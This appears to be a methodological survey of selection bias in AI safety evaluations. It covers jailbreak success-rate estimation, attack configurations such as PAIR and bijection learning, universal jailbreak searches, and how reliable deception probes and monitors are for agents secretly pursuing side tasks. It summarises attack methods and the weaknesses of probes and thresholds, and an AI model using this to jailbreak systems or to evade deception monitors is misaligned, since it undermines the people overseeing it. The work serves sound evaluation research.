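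To find that out, the tester can generate fresh responses to the winning prompt, leave out the response that got it chosen, and report the *mean* success rate. For a prompt that works 30% of the time, 20 fresh responses will contain six successes on average. The estimate is unbiased whether the tester draws five responses or 500, and more responses only make it more precise. By contrast, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 99.9%, and the chance of 20 successes is practically zero. Both describe the same prompt correctly, but neither is its success rate. (The mean corrects only for lucky responses. If the judge is wrong in the same way each time, fresh responses will repeat the error.)

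### Estimating the risk of many attempts from a few

Now suppose the tester wants to know the best-of-K result for an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts. Testing every request 1,000 times takes a lot of compute, so it would help to estimate the result from fewer attempts.

If the tester has made at least K attempts at each request, there is an exact method. With t attempts at a request and c successes, the tester works out what share of all possible groups of K attempts contain at least one success:

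1 − C(t − c, K)/C(t, K),

where C(t, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of t. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for K = 10 is 19.1%. It is unbiased if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Putting the observed success rate of 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^K gives 18.3%, and this simpler method is too low on average.

The simpler method becomes much worse when K is larger than the number of attempts the tester made. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% will produce no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. The tester would then estimate the risk as zero for any number of attempts, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

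Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how success rates vary across the whole set of requests. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and find the curve that best explains the number of successes on each request. One of its two parameters, α, describes how many requests have rates close to zero; the smaller it is, the more such requests there are. For large K, the share of requests that survive all K attempts shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). This lets the tester extend an ASR measured with t attempts:

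ASR with K attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR with t attempts) × (t/K)^α.

For example, if 100 attempts all fail for 30% of requests and α is 0.5, 1,000 attempts should all fail for about 9.5%, so the ASR rises from 70% to about 90.5%.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simple method's average error was 12.04 points, and its predictions were never too high. In one case the true figure was 92.6%, the simple method predicted 77.2% and their method predicted 89.4%. They also found another case where the ranking of attacks depends on the number of attempts. An attack that makes random changes to the text was weaker than a trained attack model on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth.

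The usual worry about the winner's curse is reversed here, because a tester who makes too few attempts and extrapolates carelessly will underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker. But Feng and colleagues' method predicts how often the judge will accept a response, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the prediction. If a judge wrongly accepts one in every thousand harmless responses, with independent errors, it will record at least one success on about 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each, even if the model never complies.

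A related problem is predicting the riskiest request a model will receive after release, when users will send far more requests than any test contains. If one request in 10,000 carries a risk above some limit, a test of 1,000 requests will probably contain none, but 50,000 requests from users have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each test request separately, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the highest risk among requests it hasn't seen. The forecasts depend heavily on the shape the researcher assumes for the rare, high-risk end of the distribution. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), one common choice, the log-normal curve, moderately underestimated the most extreme risks and so drastically underestimated how often dangerous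 requests would occur.

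## Attack configurations and test requests: choosing one setting across a whole benchmark

Jailbreak researchers also compare templates and settings across a whole benchmark and report the highest ASR as the headline figure. Readers take it as the rate to expect on other requests, and later papers use it as a baseline.

An attack's success rate can vary widely with its setting. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, succeeded against Claude 2 on 24% of requests when the task was written in Python and 74% when it was written in Go. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) cites this example and argues that researchers should publish the results for every setting they tried.

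### How far the best configuration is from the average

They tested two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The first attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request based on the target's replies. They tested nine configurations of PAIR, combining three instruction templates for the rewriting model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The second attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a secret code through worked examples and then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 configurations of this attack, combining six codes with six different numbers of teaching examples.

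Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two measures to go with the best ASR. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

where the mean is over all the configurations tested. *Union Coverage* is the share of requests that at least one configuration broke.

| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
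| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The largest gap between the best and mean ASR is 65 points, for bijection learning against Mistral-7B, and very little of it can be luck. An ASR measured on 100 requests has a standard error of at most 5 points. Even if all 36 configurations had been equally good, with independent errors, the highest score would have been only about 11 points too high on average. The true inflation is probably much smaller, because only two configurations, which scored 81% and 80%, had a realistic chance of scoring highest. If those two are equally good, the expected inflation is about 2 points, or less if their errors are correlated.

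So the 81% is untypical of the attack but barely inflated. The reverse is true of the 20 equally good templates, whose winner scored about 53% although their true ASR was 40%. Their VSM is about 0.24, all of it due to chance.

Luck may have played a larger part against Qwen3-0.6B. The winning configuration used six teaching examples and scored 52%, while the same code scored between 33% and 39% with each of the other five example counts. There is no obvious reason why six examples should work so much better than four or eight, and six equally good configurations would produce a spread this wide fairly often. The formula for the real share of a winner's lead puts the expected retest score at about 45%, although six scores are too few for a precise estimate.

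Random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, are an even clearer case. A seed that did well on one set of requests is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so a team that reported only its best seed would be reporting mostly luck. Monteuuis and colleagues ran their attacks with five seeds each and found that the ASR varied by up to 20 points between seeds for most configurations, and by 50 points for one. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

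The VSM also depends on which configurations the researchers include. The codes for bijection learning differ in how many letters they leave unchanged, and the winning configuration against Mistral-7B leaves all 26 unchanged, so the request isn't in code at all. The six configurations of this kind had an average ASR of 66%, while the 30 that changed letters averaged 6%, perhaps because such a small model can't follow the code. Without those 30, the VSM would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, and adding more like them would have pushed it towards 1. Similarly, the mean for PAIR includes attacks with a single round of rewriting, which someone who can run three rounds has no reason to use. With three rounds, the templates scored 53%, 55% and 69% against Mistral-7B, and the VSM is only 0.14.

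Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that a real attacker would use the best configuration, but argue that the best ASR leaves out requests that only the other configurations can break. They propose Union Coverage to measure those. But Union Coverage is a best-of-K rate, with up to 36 attempts at each request, and extra attempts alone would raise it. With one round of PAIR against Mistral-7B, the three templates had ASRs of 19%, 17% and 24%, and together they broke 48% of the requests. Three independent attempts with those success rates, the same for every request, would break 49%. The templates may still suit different requests, but to show this the researchers would need to run the best template three times and compare its combined coverage with that of the three templates.

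Selection does more damage when researchers compare attacks. Suppose the team with the 20 equally good templates also runs an older attack once, at its default setting, and that attack's true ASR is also 40%. The new attack will appear about 13 points better, because the team picked the highest of 20 scores for it and had only one score for the older attack.

### Choosing on some prompts and scoring on others

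MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, chose its attack settings and measured its results on different prompts (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). For each attack, it tried a range of documented settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, had people and language models judge the responses, and kept the settings with the highest ASRs. It excluded the development prompts from the results and sent 264 requests to eight models, both plainly and in jailbreak form. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

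Any luck that the winning settings had on the development prompts doesn't inflate the 18.65%, but it did affect which settings won. With 15 prompts, an ASR near 50% has a standard error of 13 points for a single model. (Averaging over three models could reduce this to about 7.5 points, but only if their errors were independent.)

Suppose an attack has ten settings whose true ASRs average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each setting is tested on 15 requests against one model, the winner will score about 75% on average, but its true ASR will average about 59%. Scoring the winner on fresh requests would remove these 16 points of inflation. However, the truly best setting would average about 65%, so the benchmark would still use an attack about 6 points weaker than the best one, and models would look safer than they are against that setting.

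Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo was one of the three models used to choose the settings and one of the eight in the results. Its ASR is a fair estimate for the chosen settings, since the test prompts were new. But the settings had to work well on Qwen to be chosen, and most of the other tested models had no such influence, so comparing Qwen with the others may make it look too vulnerable.

After running the tests, the MLCommons team discovered that the same Qwen model had also helped to write the prompts for one attack. They calculated that removing this attack could lower Qwen's unsafe-response rate by at most a tenth of its safe-response rate, which would not change its grade. That limit applies only to the one attack, whereas the choice of settings could have affected Qwen's results on all eleven attacks in the analysis.

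MLCommons also chose the judge by its results, comparing several combinations of language models with human labels on 859 responses and picking the one with the best balance of errors. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The paper mentions no separate data for measuring these error rates, so the true rates for similar responses are probably somewhat higher. The measured rates clearly don't apply to the benchmark as a whole, though, because a judge with those rates would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and this one flagged 18.65% under attack.

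### Testing universal jailbreaks in stages

Testing hundreds of candidates on every request takes many queries, so Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested in stages. They were looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which they defined as single attack templates that work on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They assembled 1,500 candidates from known techniques and tested each on eight requests per area. Candidates that succeeded on at least four moved on to 24 different requests, where they had to succeed on at least half. Those that passed were then tested on all 72 requests in that area.

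A candidate with a true ASR of 40% has a 41% chance of passing the first stage and a 21% chance of passing the second. To pass the third, it needs 54 successes out of 72, which is practically impossible. The early stages let many candidates through by luck, but the last one removes them.

The final 72 requests appear to include the 32 from the earlier stages, so the final scores aren't entirely independent of the selection. The reuse makes little difference here because the early pass marks were low. For a candidate with a true ASR of 65%, the reuse would add less than one point to the expected final score.

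Chance has more effect on how many candidates pass. A template with a true ASR of 70% still has about a 20% chance of reaching 75% on 72 requests, and one with a true ASR of 80% has about an 11% chance of scoring below that. If more templates are just below the pass mark than just above it, the count will be too high. Among the 1,000 randomly assembled candidates, Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance near the pass mark could change the first two counts somewhat, but it can't explain the difference between 63 and zero.

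Many of the successful templates also share techniques, so when Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, they counted ten versions of one trick as fewer than ten separate discoveries.

### When published success rates don't reappear

MLCommons could not always reproduce the ASRs in the original papers. The MLCommons paper gives several reasons other than the winner's curse: studies define and judge success differently, newer models may resist older attacks, and an attack tuned to one model may not work on another.

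Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the judge alone can change an attack's ASR enormously. Changing the model can too. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested EquaCode, an attack that puts requests into a structured format, on ten models. Its ASR was 2% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. MLCommons gives no figures for the failed reproductions, so readers can't tell from its paper how much the winner's curse contributed.

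Fang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that published ASRs can be reproduced. They built a system of language-model agents that turns jailbreak papers into working code, and used it to rerun 30 attacks under conditions close to the originals. The new ASRs averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones. Individual differences ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. If luck had strongly inflated the published ASRs, the new ones should have been clearly lower on average.

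However, the reruns used the same benchmarks as the original papers. They would reveal a figure that depended on lucky responses, but they would be much less likely to reveal one that depended on a setting that happened to suit those particular requests. Fang and colleagues also avoided one kind of selection by taking the result for the most recent GPT model in each paper's main table rather than the highest ASR.

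The new runs also introduced a little selection. When a new ASR was more than 10 points too low, the system revised its code, reran the attack and kept the better result, but it did not do this when the ASR was too high. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Much of the improvement probably came from correcting real mistakes in the code. Without the reruns, the average difference across all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points, still a small drop, instead of +0.26.

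### Choosing requests by how models answered them

The requests in a benchmark can also be selected using model results. MLCommons began with about 12,000 prompts and sent them to 12 models. It kept a prompt only if at least two models gave an unsafe response. In each hazard category, it then took the 75 remaining prompts with the most safe responses, and two people selected the final 24. MLCommons wanted requests that were really harmful but that most models refused, so that a jailbreak would have refusals to overcome.

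Every selected request had therefore received unsafe responses from at least two of the 12 models (16.7%). When MLCommons sent the same requests to the eight models in the benchmark, only 11.08% of the responses were unsafe.

Regression to the mean would produce a drop like this. Suppose 90% of the original prompts have a 5% chance of getting an unsafe response from any given model, and the other 10% have a 20% chance. Among prompts with exactly two unsafe responses out of 12, about three quarters will have the 5% chance, because there are so many more of them to begin with. New models would give unsafe responses to these two-response prompts only 8.6% of the time. The real drop may also have other causes. For example, the eight tested models may be safer than the 12 used for screening.

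MLCommons collected new responses to the plain requests, so the drop doesn't distort its comparison between those requests and the jailbreaks. If it had reused the screening responses as its baseline, the attacks would have appeared to raise the unsafe rate by at most 2 points, instead of 7.57.

The screening would still bias the results if some of the tested models had also taken part in it. A request that a model answered unsafely once is more likely than average to get an unsafe answer from that model again. This would raise the model's baseline rate of unsafe answers and make the jailbreaks look less effective against it. Three of the eight models did give fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. MLCommons suggests several explanations, such as models failing to understand the altered prompts. Overlap with the 12 screening models might be another, but the paper doesn't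 name them, so outsiders can't check.

Researchers can also build an entire benchmark out of successful attacks. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates attack prompts and selects those that work best against a small group of development models. The benchmark will tend to make those models look too vulnerable, partly because some prompts succeeded by luck and partly because the prompts suit those models. Models not used in the selection don't have this disadvantage.

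Picking out the most striking category of requests is another form of selection. In the MLCommons results, violent crimes had the lowest baseline rate of unsafe responses (1.56%) and the largest increase under attack (15.11 points). The MLCommons paper explains that attacks have the most refusals to bypass where models refuse most often. That is plausible, but chance would create the same pattern. The increase is the rate under attack minus the baseline, so a baseline that is too low by luck makes the increase too large by the same amount. With only 24 requests in each category, such errors could easily be several points.

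### Defences chosen for a low success rate

When a developer chooses a defence for its low ASR, scoring it on new requests corrects only part of the error. If the attacks stay the same, the chosen defence may still be one that happened to work well against those attacks.

The number of attacks can therefore matter more than the number of requests. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B and found an average ASR of 9%. Half the attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. Five of the 30 had an ASR of 20% or more. A tester who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would have a 37% chance of missing all of these.

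Suppose a developer tests ten equally good defences against the same five attacks. Each defence has a true average ASR of 30%, and its ASR varies from attack to attack with a standard deviation of 25 points. With only five attacks, the measured average has a standard error of 11 points, even if the developer uses thousands of requests. If the errors are independent across defences, the lowest measured ASR will be about 13% on average. This underestimate will be smaller if the same attacks tend to defeat all ten defences.

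Much larger drops probably have other causes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, and found a gap of 57.2 points between performance on public benchmark prompts and on new ones. The paper suggests that the guardrails may have been overfitted to the public benchmarks or trained on their prompts. Choosing a lucky version could add to such a gap but is very unlikely to account for most of it. Even the best of 100 equally good versions, tested on only 50 prompts, would look less than 20 points better than it is.

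## Probes: choosing the layer, token position, random seed and threshold

A deception probe is usually one of many versions that its designers built or could have built. Picking the best one can inflate its AUROC, just as picking the best attack template inflates an ASR. This selection is easier to miss with probes because most of the choices look like routine settings.

### The choices behind one probe

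Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described a widely copied probe design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They gave a model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and recorded its activations on the statement. They used logistic regression to find a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum tends to be higher under the deceptive instruction than under the honest one. To score a new response, a researcher calculates this sum for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the results.

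Someone who builds such a probe has to choose:

- the layer whose activations the probe reads;
- the tokens to use, for instance only the last one, all of them, or a weighted average that the probe learns;
- the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from fitting quirks of its training examples;
- the training prompt, meaning the exact wording of the honest and deceptive instructions;
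- the random seed, if the probe is a small neural network whose training starts from random weights;
- the sign, meaning whether a high score indicates deception or honesty;
- the alarm threshold, the score above which a monitoring system flags a response.

Combining 32 layers, three token rules, five regularisation strengths, four prompts and ten seeds gives 19,200 candidates, before anyone chooses a sign or a threshold. If the candidates were all equally good and independent, m(K) would be about 4.0, compared with 2.07 for the 32 layers alone, so 600 times as many candidates would not quite double the inflation.

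Real searches can be nearly this large. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) prepared 57 pairs of training prompts, 12 sets of training statements, five token rules and three layers, giving 10,260 possible combinations. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The training prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the training statements 2.5% and the token rule 0.6%. They tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, and the layer would presumably have mattered more if they had included very early ones.

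Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, searched over seeds, training each of their main probes with 100. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid choosing a single best layer by having their probes read six layers, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The simpler probes average the scores from those layers.

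### How much the best layer gains by chance

Suppose a test set has 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, and a model has 32 layers that all give probes with a true AUROC of 0.80. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC, due to Hanley and McNeil, is

e² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where A is the true AUROC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of deceptive and honest responses, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here e is about 0.031. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer's AUROC would be too high by 2.07 × 0.031, or about 0.065. The researcher would report a probe with an AUROC of 0.865.

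Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the activations it receives from the layer before, and the probes are trained on the same examples and tested on the same responses. A response that misleads the probe at layer 12 will therefore usually mislead the one at layer 13. If the correlation between any two layers is 0.9, the inflation is multiplied by √0.1, which reduces it to about 0.02, and the effective number of candidates is between two and three.

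Even 0.02 may be too high, because some layers are usually better than others. If the early layers are clearly worse and only ten later ones are equally good, the inflation is about 0.015. But distant layers will have less similar errors than neighbouring ones, so a single correlation of 0.9 for all pairs is only a rough approximation.

An AUROC close to 1, like an ASR close to 100%, leaves little room for inflation. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, got scores this high with a deception probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They chose the probe's layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the training data and scoring the remaining fifth. Every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000.

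Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest of the best-scoring layers. The scores were so close to the maximum that they barely distinguished the layers. When Bajwa and Poesio tested five probes at that layer on other kinds of deception, the best scored 0.992 on a set of 54 examples but only 0.706 on 742 role-playing examples. The winner's curse can't explain the drop from 1.000 to 0.706, because choosing among layers with nearly equal scores could have inflated the result very little. In the training data, the model gave the same answer in both conditions and only the instruction made it deceptive, whereas in the role-playing set the answers differed.

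### Were sparse autoencoder probes really better?

A probe can also work on SAE features instead of raw activations. Researchers had some reason to expect this to help, since a few features that correspond to recognisable ideas might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. But SAEs come in many sizes, and each can supply a probe with few or many features, so an apparent advantage could come from picking a version that scored well by chance.

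Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, designed a comparison to prevent this. A hypothetical practitioner tunes every method in a "quiver of arrows" (the set of available probing methods), picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data and measures its AUROC on separate test data. Kantamneni and colleagues ran this procedure once with five conventional methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and again with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC shows how much adding SAE probes helps the practitioner.

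The comparison covered 113 classification tasks, such as recognising spam or ungrammatical sentences. Each task had up to 1,024 training examples, and a fifth of these, up to about 205, were used for validation. That is roughly the size of the test set in the worked example, so the validation AUROCs could easily be off by a few hundredths. The test sets were much larger, averaging 1,945 examples.

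The practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC went down slightly. Adding a useful method should not lower performance, but adding candidates gives more of them a chance to win on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that including several SAE probes may have put SAEs at a disadvantage for this reason. The SAE probes brought no average improvement with scarce training data or unbalanced classes either. (With very few training examples the practitioner chose them often, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the rule broke ties in favour of SAEs.)

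The result does not depend on the quiver rule. Kantamneni and colleagues also chose the best SAE probe and the best conventional probe by test AUROC, which lets both benefit from luck on the test data, and the SAE probes still did worse on average.

In an experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat conventional probes on 2.2% of tasks. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, while the conventional probes were still limited to the last token. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the conventional probes a good way of combining tokens too, and used validation data to choose between the versions. They made both changes at once, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. They mainly attribute the higher win rate to the weak baseline, which makes this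 more like the jailbreak comparisons in which one attack had hundreds of attempts and the other had one.

They used test AUROC to decide which SAEs to study and how many features to give each probe, a small leak that they disclosed. It probably matters little, because they averaged over many tasks and it could only raise the scores of the SAE probes, which still did worse than the conventional methods. Their choice of layer could have lowered the SAE probes' scores. They used layer 20 because the conventional methods did best there, and some tasks might have had a cleaner SAE feature at a different layer.

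In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, the paper's two first authors, describe its results as "now substantially more negative" than those in a previous post. In that post, they wrote that SAE probes "can be competitive with baselines", although the baselines usually won. They had already tuned the probes by cross-validation and scored them on 300 separate examples, so selection on the test data is unlikely to explain their earlier optimism.

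### Which data chose the probe and which data scored it

The next table shows how five recent studies made some of their main choices. The entry for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is based on a description in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Choice | Data used to choose | Data used to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Layer | Role-playing scenarios | Other deception datasets, such as concealed insider trading |
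| Kramár and colleagues | Seed and threshold | Short validation prompts | Separate test prompts, many of other kinds |
| Natarajan and colleagues, one probe for all datasets | Training prompt | 50 examples from each of three evaluation datasets | The rest of those datasets and seven others |
| Natarajan and colleagues, best probe for each dataset | Training prompt | Each evaluation dataset | The same dataset |
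| Bajwa and Poesio | Layer | Training data | Datasets of other kinds |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Training settings | Separate validation transcripts | Transcripts of agents at work, and other tests |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Threshold and follow-up question | Evaluation transcripts | The same transcripts |

Natarajan and colleagues report results from both kinds of selection. A probe with a standard training prompt had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The single probe they chose using the 150 reserved examples averaged 0.721. When they picked the best probe for each dataset from a group with prompts about specific kinds of deception, the average was 0.797. They call this last figure a ceiling found after the fact, and it includes any gain that came from chance.

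They also report that on each of the ten datasets, at least one specialised probe beat the standard one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 16 specialised probes and the standard probe were all equally good, the standard one would come first on only one dataset in 17 on average, so there would be about a 55% chance that it came first on none of the ten.

A further test suggests that much of the advantage is still real. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, picked the best of the 16 specialised probes on one half and checked its rank on the other. It came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. The results varied by dataset. On one, where the specialised probe had raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, the same probe won in nine of ten splits. On another, where the reported rise was from 0.565 to 0.727, the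 rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so that gain is more doubtful. The winners' average AUROC on the second halves would have measured the inflation directly, but they report only ranks and correlations.

Choosing the random seed mattered less than choosing the probe design in a study by Kramár and colleagues of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured performance by a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted most. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered the test error by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, and the median improvement was only 0.003. Choosing a better probe design lowered the error from 0.064 to 0.025. For many designs, another seed did much better on the test data than the chosen one. Reporting that seed's score would have been a clear case of the winner's curse,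 but Kramár and colleagues plotted it only for comparison.

They chose which design to feature in the rest of the paper after seeing the test results, but they didn't choose the one with the lowest error. The featured design had a test error of 2.64%, while two others had 2.50% and 2.53%, and repeatedly resampling the seeds showed no clear difference among the three. Any inflation from this choice is therefore probably small.

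Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes can detect when an AI agent is secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, they added a question to the transcript, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for, and read the activations on a prepared answer. They compared three questions on the evaluation transcripts. In one of their two test environments, they kept a general question, although a more specific one about hidden side tasks usually gave higher AUROCs. In the other, BashArena, they switched to the specific question, which raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on two of the three models. Chance can explain little of that gain, because they compared only three questions and had more than 3,000 episodes per model. The bigger problem is that someone monitoring a real agent might not know in advance which question will work.

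Their headline comparison also uses the best scorers of each type. The strongest probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% in the two environments, and the strongest text-only monitors had 97.7% and 97.6%. Both types had several candidates, so the inflation from selection should partly cancel, but the 0.4-point lead in the second environment could easily depend on which candidates were included.

### When ordinary validation data choose badly

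Choosing a probe on training or validation data prevents lucky choices from inflating the final score, but the choice is likely to be good only if those data resemble the target. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on translated or otherwise altered texts, the validation data no longer represented the test data, so they set the quiver rule aside and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

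Von Klinski and colleagues encountered the problem when they retested eight published probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether the probes could recognise false statements that the model made while playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They also built three tests in which true answers differed from false ones in a misleading way. In one, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it, so a probe that had learned to detect obedience instead of truth would rank the false answer above the true one.

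For each probe, they held back part of its training data and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on that part, taking the earliest if several tied. This usually gave a layer around the middle of the model, but it gave layers 4 and 5 for two probes from the Goldowsky-Dill study. One was trained on explicit instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on the answers "yes" and "no" to a single question. These examples were probably so easy that a probe could separate them at almost any layer, so the rule chose an early one.

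At those layers, most scores on the new tests were close to chance. So for these two probes, von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layer by performance on a separate role-playing dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36. They published results for both pairs of layers. The numbers below are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Test | First probe, layer 4 | First probe, layer 22 | Second probe, layer 5 | Second probe, layer 36 |
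|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, each answer with its original prompt | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Characters, both answers with the character's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Character privately believes the false answer | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| False answer obeys the instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

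The later layers moved the score further from 0.5 in all ten comparisons but improved it in only five. Selection on the role-playing data had picked out layers where the probes detected a strong signal, but that signal was not always truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues changed the rule to help two rivals of their own new probe, so the change doesn't favor their conclusion. Because the role-playing data were separate from the new tests, the scores at layers 22 and 36 aren't inflated in the usual way. If they had used each test to pick its own best layer, the layer would have suited that test, but the score on it would have been too high.

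A researcher with labelled examples from the target can avoid both problems by reserving a small part of them for choosing. Suppose the researcher has 100 deceptive and 100 honest target responses, and uses 25 of each to choose the layer and the other 150 to score it. The standard error of the final AUROC rises from 0.031 to about 0.036, a small increase compared with the inflation of 0.02 to 0.065 that the split removes.

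Fifty examples may sound like too few to choose with, since an AUROC of 0.80 measured on them has a standard error of 0.063. But all the layers face the same 50 examples, and most of the error is shared. If the correlation is 0.9, a layer with a true AUROC of 0.80 will beat one with 0.75 about 96% of the time. Layers that are closer together are harder to separate, but confusing them also costs less. Natarajan and colleagues reserved exactly this many examples from each of three datasets. (Nested cross-validation lets every example serve both purposes in turn, at the cost of more computation.)

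Without labelled target examples, a researcher can still choose a probe using what is known about the target, which helps somewhat but is far from guaranteed to work. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with artificial datasets for 16 types of deception, such as evasion or forgery, and a probe designed for each type. The matching probe ranked in the top three on eight datasets, compared with about three datasets expected from random matching, and beat the standard probe on 12.

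### The sign and the alarm threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reversed the direction of the second probe in von Klinski and colleagues' table because they found it worked better that way. Its training question was "Are you being deceptive?", so one would expect the activations for "yes" to point towards deception. They could only have known to reverse it by using responses already labelled as honest or deceptive.

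Reversing a probe changes an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a free choice of sign can make a bad probe look good. At layer 36, the five AUROCs average 0.49, about the same as guessing. If someone reversed the probe whenever its AUROC was below 0.5, the average would be 0.81. Sampling luck would explain very little of that improvement, because a score of 0.000 is a perfect ranking in reverse. But to get that average in use, someone would have to know which way to read the probe in each kind of situation, which requires labels for each. The same problem applies to the standard probe in the Natarajan study, where reversal would raise the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626, most of the way to the specialised probe's 0.697.

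When a probe contains no information, choosing its sign creates ordinary inflation. With 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, a useless probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.041. If the researcher always reports the more favourable direction, the reported AUROC will average 0.533.

A reserved set of 50 target examples is normally enough to determine the sign of a strong probe, but not to set an alarm threshold. Harmless responses are so common that even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If the researcher sets the threshold just above the highest score among 25 honest responses, the measured false-alarm rate is zero, but the expected rate on new honest responses is 1 in 26, or about 4%. With 100 honest responses, the expected rate is about 1%.

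Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the evaluation transcripts, so that it flagged at most 1% of the harmless steps. They applied the same rule to the rival monitors, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the false-alarm rate may not be 1% on other data. They had 16,896 harmless steps for their largest Qwen model. These came from only 14 scenarios, and steps within a scenario are likely to resemble each other, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

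A threshold can transfer badly to prompts unlike those used to set it. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on both short and long ones. One design flagged 1.1% of the ordinary short prompts in the test data but 82% of the ordinary long ones. Setting its threshold for long prompts would have required harmless long prompts, which are much easier to collect than real attacks.

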